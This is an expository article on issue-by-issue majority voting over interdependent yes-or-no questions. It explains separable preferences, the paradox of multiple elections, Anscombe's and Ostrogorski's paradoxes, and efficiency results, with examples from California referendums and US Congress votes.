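# Issue-by-issue majority voting on interdependent yes-or-no questions, with sincere and strategic voters

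## What does it mean to vote issue by issue, and when are issues interdependent?

In issue-by-issue majority voting, a group holds a separate majority vote on each of several yes-or-no questions, and the winning answers together form its decision. Referendums with several propositions on one ballot work this way, and so do some committees and courts. The method is a topic in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences or judgments into a common decision. Game theory also applies when voters choose their ballots based on how they expect others to vote.

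Issue-by-issue voting is easy to run and familiar, but it treats every question as independent, and often the questions are not. On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Californians voted on eleven propositions. Two of them were different plans to raise taxes for education, as Lang and Xia (2016) note in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*. A voter who wanted one tax rise but not both could not express that preference on the ballot.

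### The model

There are n voters and p issues, and each issue is a question answered yes (Y) or no (N). A combination is one answer to every issue. With three issues, YNY means yes on the first, no on the second and yes on the third. There are 2^p combinations, so three issues give eight, and the 28 statewide propositions on California's 1990 ballot gave about 268 million. Each voter ranks the combinations from best to worst, and this ranking is the voter's preference order. The theory usually uses strict orders, in which no two combinations tie.

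Each voter's ballot contains only one answer per issue, which is much less information than that ranking. Issue-by-issue majority voting gives each issue the answer that most voters chose, and the resulting string of answers is the majority combination. The standard simplifying assumption is that the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains, so every issue has a clear winner.

Issue-by-issue ballots leave out much of the information in a voter's ranking of the possible combinations of outcomes. Six yes-or-no issues have 64 combinations, which can be ranked in about 1.27 × 10^89 ways (Endriss 2017, lecture slides, *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*), but a voter can cast only 64 different ballots.

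### One issue, where majority rule works well

With a single issue nothing goes missing. There are two combinations and two strict rankings, and the ballot tells them apart. Majority rule also has an unusually strong justification here. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule for two alternatives that meets a short list of conditions. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, state them as follows:

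- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which voter cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two answers alike, so if every voter switched sides the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an answer wins or ties, and one voter then switches to it from the other answer, it wins outright.

May's version of the last condition was slightly stronger because it also required a tie to break when a voter moved from indifference to a preference. Holliday and Pacuit show that the weaker version is enough.

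An example with seven voters shows why the theorem holds. Suppose four vote yes and three vote no, and a rule that meets all three conditions gives an outcome of no or a tie. By anonymity and neutrality, the outcome must then be yes or a tie whenever three vote yes and four vote no. Now suppose one of the four yes voters switches to no. The outcome was already no or a tie, so by positive responsiveness it must become no. But the count is now three yes to four no, where the outcome had to be yes or a tie. This contradiction means the outcome must be yes when four vote yes and three vote no.

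Each condition is needed. Without anonymity, the group could let one member decide everything. Without neutrality, it could use a quota rule, where yes wins only if the yes votes reach a fixed threshold, such as two-thirds. Without responsiveness, it could declare a tie every time. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) includes a version of May's theorem for quota rules.

Majority rule on one issue also gives voters no reason to misreport their preference. A vote affects the result only when the voter is pivotal, meaning that the other votes are so evenly split that this one settles the issue. A pivotal voter gets whichever outcome they vote for, so a sincere vote can never hurt the person who casts it.

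May's theorem covers only two alternatives, though, and two yes-or-no issues already give four possible combinations of answers. The theorem justifies the majority answer on each issue separately, but whether the group can endorse those answers together depends on how the issues bear on one another.

### Two kinds of interdependence

Issues can be linked in voters' preferences. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, describe a voter who likes several bond issues about equally but worries that the state's credit rating will fall if they all pass. If there are two bond issues, this voter wants the second to pass only if the first fails. The law allows both to pass, and a neighbor who isn't worried about the credit rating may see no link between them.

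Issues can also be linked by logic, law or arithmetic, and these links hold for every voter. Suppose a court must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is liable, where liability follows exactly when the first two answers are yes. Of the eight combinations, only YYY, YNN, NYN and NNN make legal sense, so only these are feasible. Similarly, if a club must fill two seats from four candidates, and each candidate is a yes-or-no issue, only six of the sixteen combinations are feasible. The bond example also becomes a case of this kind if the law caps borrowing at the cost of one bond.

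When issues are logically connected, separate majorities can produce a contradictory verdict even when each judge's answers are consistent (the doctrinal paradox), but anyone who reads the verdict can see the contradiction. If the issues are linked only by voters' preferences, the majorities can produce a combination that voters dislike, but the ballots record one answer per issue, so nobody can tell from them what voters thought of the whole combination.

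### Separable preferences

A voter has separable preferences when their preferred answer on each issue stays the same whatever the group decides on the others. Formally, for any issue and any two ways *a* and *b* of settling the others, the voter prefers yes with *a* to no with *a* exactly when they prefer yes with *b* to no with *b*. If this fails for at least one issue, the preferences are nonseparable.

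The ranking YY > NY > YN > NN is separable, since the voter wants yes on each issue regardless of the other. Brams and his coauthors contrast it with a voter facing one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build new prisons:

YY > NN > NY > YN.

If sentences get longer, this voter wants the prisons; if they don't, the voter would rather not build. The issues are complements, each more welcome when the other passes. The worried bond voter might have the ranking

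YN > NY > NN > YY,

and here the issues are substitutes, each less welcome when the other passes.

A voter's preference on one issue can depend on the outcome of another without the reverse being true. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2020) gives the example of a city voting on whether to sponsor a professional sports team and whether to build a stadium. A voter who ranks the outcomes YY > YN > NN > NY, with the team vote listed first, wants the team with or without a stadium, but wants the stadium only if there is a team.

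Voters with separable preferences can treat each issue as though it were the only one. Voting sincerely therefore never hurts them, just as in a majority vote on a single yes-or-no issue, so issue-by-issue voting is strategy-proof when all voters have such preferences.

### Single issues and groups of issues

With three or more issues there is a stronger property that goes by the same name. It requires that the voter's ranking of the possible answers on any *group* of issues, and not just on any single one, stay the same whatever happens on the rest. Hodge and Klima's textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* separates the two properties with a dessert. The issues are whether to include chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream, in that order, and the ranking is

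YYY > YNY > NYY > NNY > YYN > NYN > YNN > NNN.

This person wants each ingredient whatever else is in the bowl, so their preferences are separable issue by issue. But their preferences over syrup and milk as a pair depend on whether there is ice cream. With ice cream, they prefer syrup without milk (a sundae) to milk without syrup. Without ice cream, they prefer a glass of milk to a glass of syrup.

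If a ranking has the stronger property, flipping every answer in every combination reverses the ranking. Suppose a voter prefers combination x to combination y. The preference can't depend on the issues where x and y agree, so it stays the same if we flip the answers to those issues. This turns x into the opposite of y and y into the opposite of x, so the voter must prefer the opposite of y to the opposite of x. This gives a quick test, which the dessert ranking fails because its second entry is YNY but its second from last is YNN, not NYN.

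Authors use "separable" for both properties, so comparing results across papers is risky. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) applies the word to single issues. *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting* (Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley, 2017) applies it to every group of issues. Brams and his coauthors also reserve "separable" for a stricter property and call the single-issue property "independent". *Separable Preference Orders* (Hodge, 2002) introduced "monoseparable" for preferences that are separable on each single issue but not necessarily on larger groups. From here on, "separable" without qualification means the single-issue property, which makes an issue-by-issue ballot easy to fill in because the ballot asks about one issue at a time. The stronger property matters when voters weigh a loss on one issue against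 a gain on another.

### How rare are separable preferences?

Two yes-or-no issues give four combinations, which can be strictly ranked in 4! = 24 ways. Of these rankings, 8 are separable. In a separable ranking, any of the four combinations can come first, the opposite combination must come last, and the other two can go in either order, which gives 4 × 2 = 8.

For three issues there are 8! = 40,320 strict rankings, of which 384, just under 1%, are separable. Suppose a voter's favorite is YYY. A separable ranking then puts NNN last and places each two-yes combination above the two combinations formed by changing one of its yeses to a no. Either all three two-yes combinations come before all three one-yes combinations (6 × 6 = 36 rankings), or a single one-yes combination comes before the last two-yes combination (12 rankings). That makes 48 rankings for each of the eight possible favorites.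 Gehrlein and his coauthors count only 12 rankings per favorite, or 96 in all, that have the stronger property.

The share keeps falling as issues are added. Beveridge and Calaway cite a proof by Hodge and TerHaar that a randomly drawn ranking becomes almost certain to have no separable group of issues except the group containing every issue.

The figures of 67% and over 99% are the shares of possible rankings that are nonseparable. They equal shares of voters only if every ranking is equally likely, and Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker concede that this is "surely not the case" for real propositions. Writers on referendums still often cite the figures as a sign of trouble, and the abstract of Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker's paper uses them to conclude that simultaneous votes are problematic.

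The assumption that all rankings are equally likely fits the paper's own data poorly. In 1990, about 1.38 million voters in Los Angeles County answered yes or no on all three of a set of environmental propositions, covering forests, water projects and parks. About 62% of them voted YYY or NNN, compared with the 25% or so expected under the assumption if everyone voted sincerely. Brams and his coauthors suspect that most of these voters had largely separable preferences, because someone who wants all three measures probably prefers two to one and one to none. Separable preferences should be the normal case for unrelated issues, such as a parks bond and a change to the rules for electing judges, though under the assumption only a third of voters would have them.

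The structure of real preferences can also make issues interdependent. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, model voters who care what the whole package costs, and find that their preferences are nonseparable in all but the most extreme cases. They also find that such preferences are rare in randomly generated electorates, so random draws miss a common reason for issues to be linked. How many voters have separable preferences depends on the particular ballot, and counting rankings does little to predict it.

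### A two-issue example

Hodge and Klima's chapter illustrates the remaining terms with a small example. A college short of parking spaces holds a vote in which three roommates are the only voters. They vote on whether to double the price of a student permit (the first issue) and whether to build a new garage (the second).

| Rank | Dave | Mike | Pete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YN | NY | NN |
| 2 | NY | YY | NY |
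| 3 | YY | YN | YN |
| 4 | NN | NN | YY |

Only Pete's preferences are separable. A sincere voter casts a ballot that matches their favorite combination. If all three vote sincerely, the ballots are YN, NY and NN. Each proposal gets one yes and two noes, so the majority combination is NN.

Dave and Mike both rank NN last. NN is the Condorcet loser because it loses two to one to each of the other three combinations in head-to-head majority votes. NY is the Condorcet winner, meaning that no other combination beats it head to head. It defeats YN and NN by two to one and YY unanimously. YY is Pareto-dominated because every voter prefers NY to it.

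Dave can change the outcome from his last choice to his second choice, NY, by voting NY instead of YN. The higher price will fail however he votes, because Mike and Pete both vote against it, but they split on the garage, so Dave's vote decides it. Without the higher price, Dave would rather have the garage than nothing. A strategic vote like this is a ballot chosen for its expected effect on the outcome, whether or not it matches the voter's favorite.

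Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker proved a result that helps explain how the sincere ballots went wrong. Issue-by-issue majority always selects the combination with the highest total score when each ballot gives every combination one point for each issue on which they agree and subtracts one for each issue on which they differ. Dave's sincere ballot, YN, therefore gives 2 points to YN, 0 to YY and NN, and −2 to NY, which puts Dave's second choice at the bottom and last choice in the middle. Mike's ballot also gives NN 0, and NN wins with 2 points, all from Pete.

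## Can the winning combination be one that no voter chose?

When the three roommates voted sincerely, the majority combination matched Pete's ballot, but with three or more issues it may match no voter's ballot. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named this outcome in *The paradox of multiple elections*. The paradox occurs when the majority combination gets the fewest votes, or ties for the fewest, counting a ballot as a vote for a combination only if the two agree on every issue.

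Their main example has thirteen voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents it with three yes-or-no propositions:

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| YYY | 1 |
| YYN | 1 |
| YNY | 1 |
| NYY | 1 |
| YNN | 3 |
| NYN | 3 |
| NNY | 3 |
| NNN | 0 |

The first proposition gets six yes votes, from the YYY, YYN and YNY voters and the three YNN voters, and seven no votes. The second and third propositions have the same tally, so the majority combination is NNN, the only one of the eight that nobody voted for. In a preprint of the article, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker note that thirteen is the smallest number of voters for which the winning combination can have fewer votes than every other combination. If it only has to tie for the fewest, three voters are enough. With the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, yes wins every proposition 2–1, so YYY wins although nobody voted for it.

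Large enough majorities rule out a winning combination that no voter chose. If nobody abstains and no ballot matches the winning combination, every ballot has at least one losing answer, so there must be at least as many losing answers as voters. The thirteen voters gave 18 losing answers, six on each issue. With two issues, the winning combination always has at least one vote, because each losing side is less than half of the electorate. It can still finish third of four, as when one voter chooses YY, two choose YN and two choose NY. With three issues, the winning combination is certain to have a vote if every winning answer gets more than two-thirds of the vote. With 28 issues, the same guarantee would require majorities of more than 96% on every issue.

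With four issues, the winning combination can be the exact opposite of the most popular one, which Brams and colleagues call a complete reversal. In their example with eleven voters, two voters choose each of YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY, and the other three choose NNNN, making it the most popular combination. Each issue gets six yes votes and five no votes, so YYYY wins even though no voter chose it.

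Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, showed that the combinations close to the winner can also receive no votes. Suppose five voters cast the ballots YYYNN, NYYYN, NNYYY, YNNYY and YYNNY. Every issue passes 3–2, so YYYYY wins, but nobody voted for it or for any combination with four yeses.

### How partial support adds up

Even when no voter chose the winning combination, it has a lot in common with the ballots. Issue-by-issue majority picks the combination that matches the most individual answers across all the ballots. The parking example illustrated this, and the proof is short.

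Write a yes as +1, a no as −1 and an abstention as 0. Let v_ij be voter i's answer on issue j, and let c_j be the answer that combination c gives on that issue. The product c_j × v_ij is 1 if the ballot and the combination agree on issue j and −1 if they disagree. The total score of c is the sum of these products over all voters and issues:

Σ_i Σ_j c_j v_ij = Σ_j c_j (Σ_i v_ij) = Σ_j c_j m_j,

where m_j is the number of yes votes on issue j minus the number of no votes. Each c_j appears in only one term of the last sum. The total is therefore largest when c_j is +1 wherever yes leads and −1 wherever no leads, and that is the majority combination. Brams and colleagues prove this for any number of issues, with abstentions allowed.

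The winning combination can be one that no voter chose, but unless every issue is tied, at least one ballot must agree with it on more issues than it disagrees. This is because the total number of agreements minus disagreements, counted across all ballots and issues, equals the sum of the winning margins, which is positive.

In the thirteen-voter example, NNN scores 3 because N wins each of the three questions by one vote. Counted by ballot, the nine with a single yes each add one point, the three with two yeses each subtract one, and the YYY ballot subtracts three. YNN scores only 1, although three voters chose it. Their ballots add nine points, but the six NYN and NNY ballots subtract six, and the other four subtract a net two.

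Brams and colleagues call votes for the winning combination coherent support, and votes that match it on only two of the three issues incoherent support. They give each coherent vote three points and each incoherent vote one, and subtract the same number of points for each vote for the opposite combination. NNN received no votes and its opposite, YYY, received one, so NNN's coherent support is −3 points. YNN, NYN and NNY, which each match NNN on two issues, received three votes each, and their opposites received one each, so NNN's incoherent support is +6 points.

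This also shows that, with three issues, a combination with the fewest votes can win only if each of its three neighbors gets more votes than that neighbor's opposite and the three leads are similar in size. If a large group of voters all favored the same neighbor, that neighbor would win instead.

### The Los Angeles ballots

Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in images of about 1.8 million ballots cast in Los Angeles County in November 1990. No ballot matched the county's winning side on all 28 statewide propositions.

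They found this unsurprising. There were 2^28 possible combinations, so more than 99% would have received no votes even if every ballot had been different. Between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters abstained on each proposition, and a single abstention kept a ballot from matching the winning combination. Even if nobody had abstained and each voter had an independent 60% chance of being on the winning side of each proposition, only about one ballot in 1.6 million would have matched on all 28. With this many propositions, the lack of a matching ballot is therefore almost no evidence of whether voters disliked the result.

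The three environmental propositions are a better test because they give only eight combinations and the county's voters had good reason to see them as related. A forest initiative won by 48.7% to 43.9%, a water bond lost by 42.2% to 43.8%, and a parks bond won by 45.7% to 42.1%, with the other voters abstaining. In that order, the majority combination was YNY. Exactly 99,176 ballots (5.9%) had that combination, while 430,807 had YYY.

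Brams and colleagues also counted votes for whole combinations in two ways that take abstentions into account. Approval counting gives a full vote to every combination that the ballot doesn't contradict, so a voter who votes yes on the first two issues and abstains on the third supports both YYY and YYN. A voter who abstains on m issues casts 2^m votes. Split counting divides one vote per voter equally among the same combinations. The table gives the results for the five combinations with the most direct votes, with the last three columns rounded to the nearest thousand.

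| Combination | Direct votes | Total agreement | Approval counting | Split counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 430,807 | 132,000 | 549,000 | 474,000 |
| NNN | 422,916 | −132,000 | 487,000 | 446,000 |
| YNN | 129,729 | 27,000 | 206,000 | 153,000 |
| NYY | 128,153 | −27,000 | 197,000 | 152,000 |
| YNY | 99,176 | 187,000 | 202,000 | 135,000 |

YYY wins under both alternatives, and YNY comes fourth under approval counting and fifth under split counting. Abstentions have little to do with this result, since YYY leads YNY by about 332,000 direct votes and approval counting adds only about 16,000 to that lead. The winner changes because both methods count whole ballots instead of counting the answers to each question separately.

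The figures don't show that voters would have preferred YYY to YNY, though Brams and colleagues call YNY a "dubious" compromise and think another outcome would arguably have been more acceptable. YYY and YNY differ only on the water bond, which slightly more people voted against than for. If voters had separable preferences, as Brams and colleagues suspect most YYY and NNN voters did, everyone who voted against the bond would prefer YNY to YYY. YNY would then beat YYY in a head-to-head vote, despite having less than a quarter as many direct votes. NNN voters, a quarter of the total, would get their way on one proposition under YNY and on none under YYY.

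Approval counting can also elect a combination that no voter chose, though it seems designed to avoid this. In another example from Brams and colleagues, three voters vote YY, two vote no on the first issue and abstain on the second, and two abstain on the first and vote no on the second. Issue-by-issue majority elects YY, with three yes votes to two no votes on each issue. Approval counting gives YY three votes and NN four, so NN wins although nobody voted no on both issues.

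### Congress and divided government

The House of Representatives produced a milder case in 1993, with the two most important votes of Bill Clinton's first two years as president. It passed the budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in November, but only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% voted for NAFTA alone, 32% for the budget alone and 14% for neither, so the winning combination came third of four, the lowest place possible with two issues. No Republicans and 84% of Democrats voted for the budget, while 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted for NAFTA. This hardly seems a failure of majority rule, since a member who lost on one bill could still be content to have won on the other.

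The preprint's main illustration is divided government in the United States, where voters choose a president, a senator and a representative separately. Brams and colleagues had no individual ballots, so they treated congressional districts as voters. In 1976 the winning combination, Democrats for all three offices, was also the most common, occurring in 40.8% of the districts that had a Senate race. In 1980 the country elected a Republican president and Senate and a Democratic House, a combination that occurred in only 14.3% of such districts and was the fourth most common of eight. These figures probably understate how often individual voters split their tickets, because they record only which party carried each district for each office.

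### What separate counts leave out

Saari and Sieberg (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, trace the problem to an unanticipated loss of available information. They use geometry to find every division of voters among the combinations that would produce the separate results, and then compute how likely different divisions are.

In the House votes, about 50% of members voted for the budget and 54% for NAFTA. From those two figures alone, the share voting for both could be anything from 4% to 50%. Similarly, the 7–6 results in the thirteen-voter example would also occur if seven people voted NNN and six voted YYY. Any rule that uses only the separate totals must treat these two electorates alike, although a majority voted for NNN in one and nobody did in the other.

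Saari and Sieberg argue that the same kind of loss explains Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of a data set reverses in the whole. They extend the explanation to Arrow's theorem, under which no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives can meet a few reasonable conditions at once.

Their diagnosis applies to the count, which doesn't keep each ballot's answers together. Officials could keep them together by tallying whole ballots, as Brams and colleagues did for Los Angeles. But whole ballots don't contain voters' second choices, so no way of counting can recover them.

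### Is a winner without votes a bad outcome?

*Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that with four or more alternatives, a Condorcet winner need not be anyone's first choice. Counting only first choices can therefore rank the Condorcet winner last.

Choosing the most popular combination of answers can also produce a poor result. In Los Angeles, the most common ballot that took a position on any proposition was no on all 28, with 1.72% of the total. Choosing that combination would have defeated all eleven propositions that the county's voters approved. The complete reversal also looks less troubling because eight of the eleven voters agree with YYYY on three issues and with NNNN on only one. If all the voters care about the issues equally, YYYY beats NNNN by eight votes to three.

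Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve or rank whole combinations, but they don't conclude that the most popular combination should win. They see a possible "clash between two different meanings of social choice" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Later work often compares whole combinations by head-to-head majorities instead of by first choices. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025), for example, describes a tension between majorities on individual topics and majorities between complete proposals. Head-to-head comparison is a better test than direct support because it takes account of what voters think of combinations other than their favorite.

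When logic rules out some combinations, a winning combination with no votes is a warning sign that the result may be one of them. If every ballot is consistent but the majority's answers contradict each other, no voter can have chosen the winning combination. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, treats Condorcet cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as an instance of this.

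When all combinations are feasible, the ballots alone don't reveal whether a winning combination that nobody voted for is a good or bad outcome. Suppose a town is voting on three projects, and three voters each want a different pair of them, so that the ballots are YYN, YNY and NYY. Each project passes two to one, so YYY wins without a single vote. If each voter sees the project they voted against as a harmless extra, YYY could be everyone's second choice, and it would then beat every other combination head to head by at least two to one. If the three projects together would bankrupt the town, YYY could be everyone's last choice, worse even than building nothing. The second case requires nonseparable preferences, because a voter with separable preferences whose favorite is YYN must rank NNY last.

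## Can majority voting fail even when the issues are independent?

A voter with separable preferences who gets their way on even one issue can't rank the result last, because losing that issue too would be worse. But most voters, or even all of them, can still prefer the combination that reverses every decision. The discussion below assumes that every voter has separable preferences and votes sincerely, and that no issue is tied.

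### The only possible Condorcet winner

If there is a Condorcet winner, it must be the majority combination. Any other combination gives the minority's answer on at least one issue. Changing only that answer produces a combination that everyone in the majority on that issue prefers, because their preferred answer doesn't depend on the other issues. The new combination therefore beats the original head to head, so the original isn't a Condorcet winner.

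The proof requires separable preferences. In the parking example, two of the three roommates had nonseparable preferences, and the majority combination was NN even though NY was the Condorcet winner.

The argument also shows what happens when there is no Condorcet winner. Starting from any combination, we can flip the minority answers one at a time until we reach the majority combination, and each combination on the way beats the one before it. If a rival beats the majority combination, this chain leads from the rival back to the majority combination and closes a cycle. Three voters and two issues are enough:

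- Voter A: YY > YN > NY > NN
- Voter B: YN > NN > YY > NY
- Voter C: NY > NN > YY > YN

Each issue passes 2–1, so YY is the majority combination. B and C each lost the issue they care about more, and both prefer NN to YY. But A and B prefer YN to NN, and A and C prefer YY to YN. Every combination loses to another in a majority vote, so the objection that a majority prefers something else applies to NN as well as YY.

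Kadane has the best claim to the lemma as stated here, and Park to a special case. According to Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, Park proved in 1967 that separate votes on yes-or-no measures pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, for voters whose payoffs from the measures add up. Kadane (1972), in *On division of the question*, proved the result for separable preferences in general, including issues with more than two possible answers, and credited James Crook and Charles Goetz with conjecturing part of it. Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, gave a still more abstract version and acknowledged that Kadane had proved more or less the same thing less generally.

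Kadane applied the result to a parliamentary rule called division of the question, which lets a member demand separate votes on the independent parts of a motion. If a committee automatically divides every amendment, the majority combination defeats all amendments, and no other combination does. A rival that would beat the majority combination in a single vote fails when the committee votes on the changes one by one.

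### Majorities that lose on most issues

In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that majority decisions can leave most voters on the losing side most of the time. The standard example has five voters and three issues:

| Voter | Ballot | Issues won if YYY passes | Issues won if NNN passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YNN | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | NYN | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | NNY | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | YYY | 3 | 0 |
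| 5 | YYY | 3 | 0 |

Each issue passes 3–2, so the majority combination is YYY. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. If they care about the issues equally, they prefer NNN, which would beat YYY 3–2 even though it gives the minority's answer on every issue.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that issue-by-issue majority matches the most individual answers. YYY matches nine of the fifteen answers and NNN matches six. But six of YYY's nine matches come from two voters, and a head-to-head vote gives equal weight to a voter who agrees with an outcome on all three issues and one who agrees on two. Whether YYY is a bad outcome depends on whether we want to satisfy the most voters or match the most individual answers.

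When voters care about all issues equally, the example can't be made smaller without introducing ties. With three voters, each issue has at most one losing vote, so there are at most as many losing votes as issues. If two voters each lost on more than half of the issues, there would be more losing votes than issues. With two issues, if both pass, YY ballots must outnumber NN ballots. Only voters with NN ballots prefer NN to YY, so a majority can't prefer NN.

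Ostrogorski's paradox is broader. It occurs when the majority combination loses to at least one other combination, which need not be its opposite. If we add a fourth issue that all five voters support, the ballots become YNNY, NYNY, NNYY, YYYY and YYYY, and YYYY wins. YYYY also beats NNNN by 2–0, because voters 1, 2 and 3 agree with each on two issues and are indifferent. But NNNY beats YYYY by 3–2, since both include Y on the fourth issue and only the first three affect the comparison.

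If all voters give the issues the same weights, Ostrogorski's paradox occurs exactly when Anscombe's occurs on some subset of the issues, as Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) prove in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. This is because a voter comparing two combinations can ignore the issues on which they agree, and the combinations are opposites on the rest.

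Mbih and Valeu (2016) studied how often the paradoxes occur when ballots are random. In the simplest such model, each voter tosses a coin on each issue. For five voters and three issues, we can count the cases of Anscombe's paradox. If YYY wins, there are at most six losing votes, and the paradox requires three voters to cast at least two of them each. Those three ballots must therefore be YNN, NYN and NNY, and the other two must be YYY. There are 60 ways to assign these ballots to the voters. Multiplying by the eight possible winning combinations gives 480 cases out of 32,768, or about 1.5%. As the number of voters grows, the chance approaches 1 in 24, or about 4%. Real voters don't toss coins, so these figures show that the paradox isn't a freak case, but not how often it happens in real votes.

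### When every voter prefers the opposite

With unequal weights, the majority combination can be Pareto-dominated. Suppose three voters want YYN, YNY and NYY. Each gives a weight of 5 to the issue on which they want no and 2 to each of the others, and ranks combinations by the total weight of the issues on which they get their way. Each issue passes 2–1, so YYY wins. The table shows the total weight each voter gets from four of the combinations.

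| Combination | Voter 1 (YYN) | Voter 2 (YNY) | Voter 3 (NYY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NNN | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| YNN | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| YYN | 9 | 2 | 2 |

All three voters prefer NNN to YYY, although each of them won on two of the three issues. Majority voting still leads from NNN to YYY, because YNN beats NNN, YYN beats YNN, and YYY beats YYN, each by 2–1.

No voter can fix this alone. Voter 1 could defeat the first or second issue by switching to no, but wants both to pass. Voters 1 and 2 could gain by trading votes, but that requires an agreement.

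In Kadane's example, each of three measures would take a dollar from a different voter and give thirty cents to each of the other two. Every measure passes 2–1, and every voter ends up forty cents poorer. Kadane suggests that the committee's best move might be to adjourn. Miller points out that Hillinger had published an example of unanimous regret in 1971 but wrongly thought that majority preferences in it were free of cycles.

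This outcome can't occur with two issues, because at least one voter always votes for the winning combination, and a voter whose favorite combination wins won't prefer any other.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove that a rule is certain to avoid Pareto-dominated outcomes if and only if it always picks a combination that at least one voter voted for. If a voter's ballot matches the winning combination, that voter prefers it to every other. If no ballot matches, every voter lost on at least one issue. The ballots don't show how much voters care about each issue, so each voter may care about one lost issue more than all the others combined. In that case, they would all prefer the combination with every result reversed.

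Unanimous regret is therefore possible exactly when no voter chose the winning combination, but that does not prove regret. In the town voting on three projects, such a winner could be everyone's second choice.

Unanimous regret also requires voters to disagree about which issues matter most. If they all use the same weights, the majority combination has the highest total weighted agreement, by the same proof as for unweighted agreement. A rival that every voter preferred would have a higher total, which is impossible. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver note this exception for equal weights, which are a severe restriction on preferences. Anscombe's paradox, by contrast, can occur even when all voters use equal weights.

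### Would another rule do better?

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver also consider other voting rules that treat all voters alike and apply the same method to each issue separately. With three or more issues, or an even number of voters, none of these rules always avoids the problem. For example, the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY give each issue two yeses and one no, so any such rule must give the same answer on all three issues. The result is YYY or NNN, neither of which anyone voted for.

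With two issues and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule of this kind that never produces an outcome every voter likes less than some other outcome. Suppose instead that three voters must be unanimous for a proposal to pass, and that they vote YN, NY and YY. Both proposals fail, but all three voters may prefer YY to NN.

*Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) drops the requirements that the rule treat voters alike and use the same method on every issue. It studies elections in which voters fill several seats separately, and a seat with two candidates is equivalent to a yes-or-no issue. Even then, with at least three seats, the only seat-by-seat rule that never picks a Pareto-dominated result is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favorites always win. The same is true with two seats if at least one has three or more candidates. The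 theorem requires the rule to work for every possible set of separable rankings.

For yes-or-no issues, the proof is fairly short. A rule that never picks a Pareto-dominated combination must follow the voters whenever they are unanimous on an issue. If all the voters start at no on an issue and switch to yes one at a time in a fixed order, at some point one voter's switch changes the group's answer to yes. That person is the turning voter for the issue.

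Suppose two issues have different turning voters, say the third in line for issue 1 and the fifth for issue 2. If the first three voters want yes on both issues and the rest want no on both, the rule answers yes on issue 1 and no on issue 2. If the first three also care more about issue 2 and the rest care more about issue 1, everyone prefers to reverse both answers, so the rule has picked a Pareto-dominated combination. To avoid such outcomes, all issues must have the same turning voter.

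Now suppose the turning voter isn't a dictator, so there are votes on issue 3 that make them lose, and suppose those votes are cast. On issue 1, only the voters ahead of the turning voter vote yes, so the answer is no. On issue 2, the turning voter and everyone ahead vote yes, so the answer is yes. The turning voter therefore wins on issues 1 and 2 but loses on issue 3. Reversing all three answers gives issue 3 to the turning voter, issue 1 to everyone ahead and issue 2 to everyone behind. If every voter cares most about the issue they gain, they all prefer the reversal. The rule can avoid this only if the turning voter never loses.

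Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem shows that every separate-vote rule other than dictatorship fails to guarantee efficiency for some set of preferences, but it doesn't show how common such preferences are. Their conclusion that there is little reason to expect desirable results from a rule that can't guarantee efficiency therefore seems too strong. They concede that in an electorate of thousands or millions, almost every outcome is likely to be somebody's favorite, which would make unanimous regret impossible. They also note that this reasoning doesn't hold when there are vastly more combinations than voters. In Los Angeles County, no ballot matched the winning side on all 28 propositions, so the ballots don't rule out unanimous regret. But it would have required each of about 1.8 million voters to prefer reversing every result. In large elections, a more realistic worry is that a majority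 would prefer another combination.

### When is the majority combination safe?

The simplest guarantee comes from *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (Wagner, 1983). If the winning side averages at least three-fourths of the voters across the issues, a majority of voters can't be on the losing side on a majority of issues.

If more than half of the n voters each lose on more than half of the p issues, they cast more than (n/2) × (p/2) = np/4 losing votes between them. The losing sides then average more than a quarter of the voters per issue, so the winning sides average less than three-fourths.

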